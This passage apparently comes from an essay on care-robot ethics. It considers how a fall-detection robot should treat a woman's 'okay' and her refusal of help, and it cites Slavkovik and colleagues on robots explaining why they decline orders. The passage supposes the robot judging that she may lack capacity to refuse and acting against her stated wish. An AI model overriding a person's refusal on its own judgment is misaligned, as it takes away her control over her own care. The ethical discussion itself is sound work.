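Under conditional acceptance, "okay" would stop the countdown and start a short conversation about whether the woman hit her head and what she remembers. The software would also need to recognise a refusal, because none of its four commands lets her say that she is hurt but doesn't want anyone called. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a robot should explain why whenever it declines an order, so that the person can judge whether to overrule it. If the robot assessed that the woman might lack the capacity or information to refuse, it would have to explain why before calling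 anyone. If she was still on the floor when she said "okay", it would set a timer and ask again.
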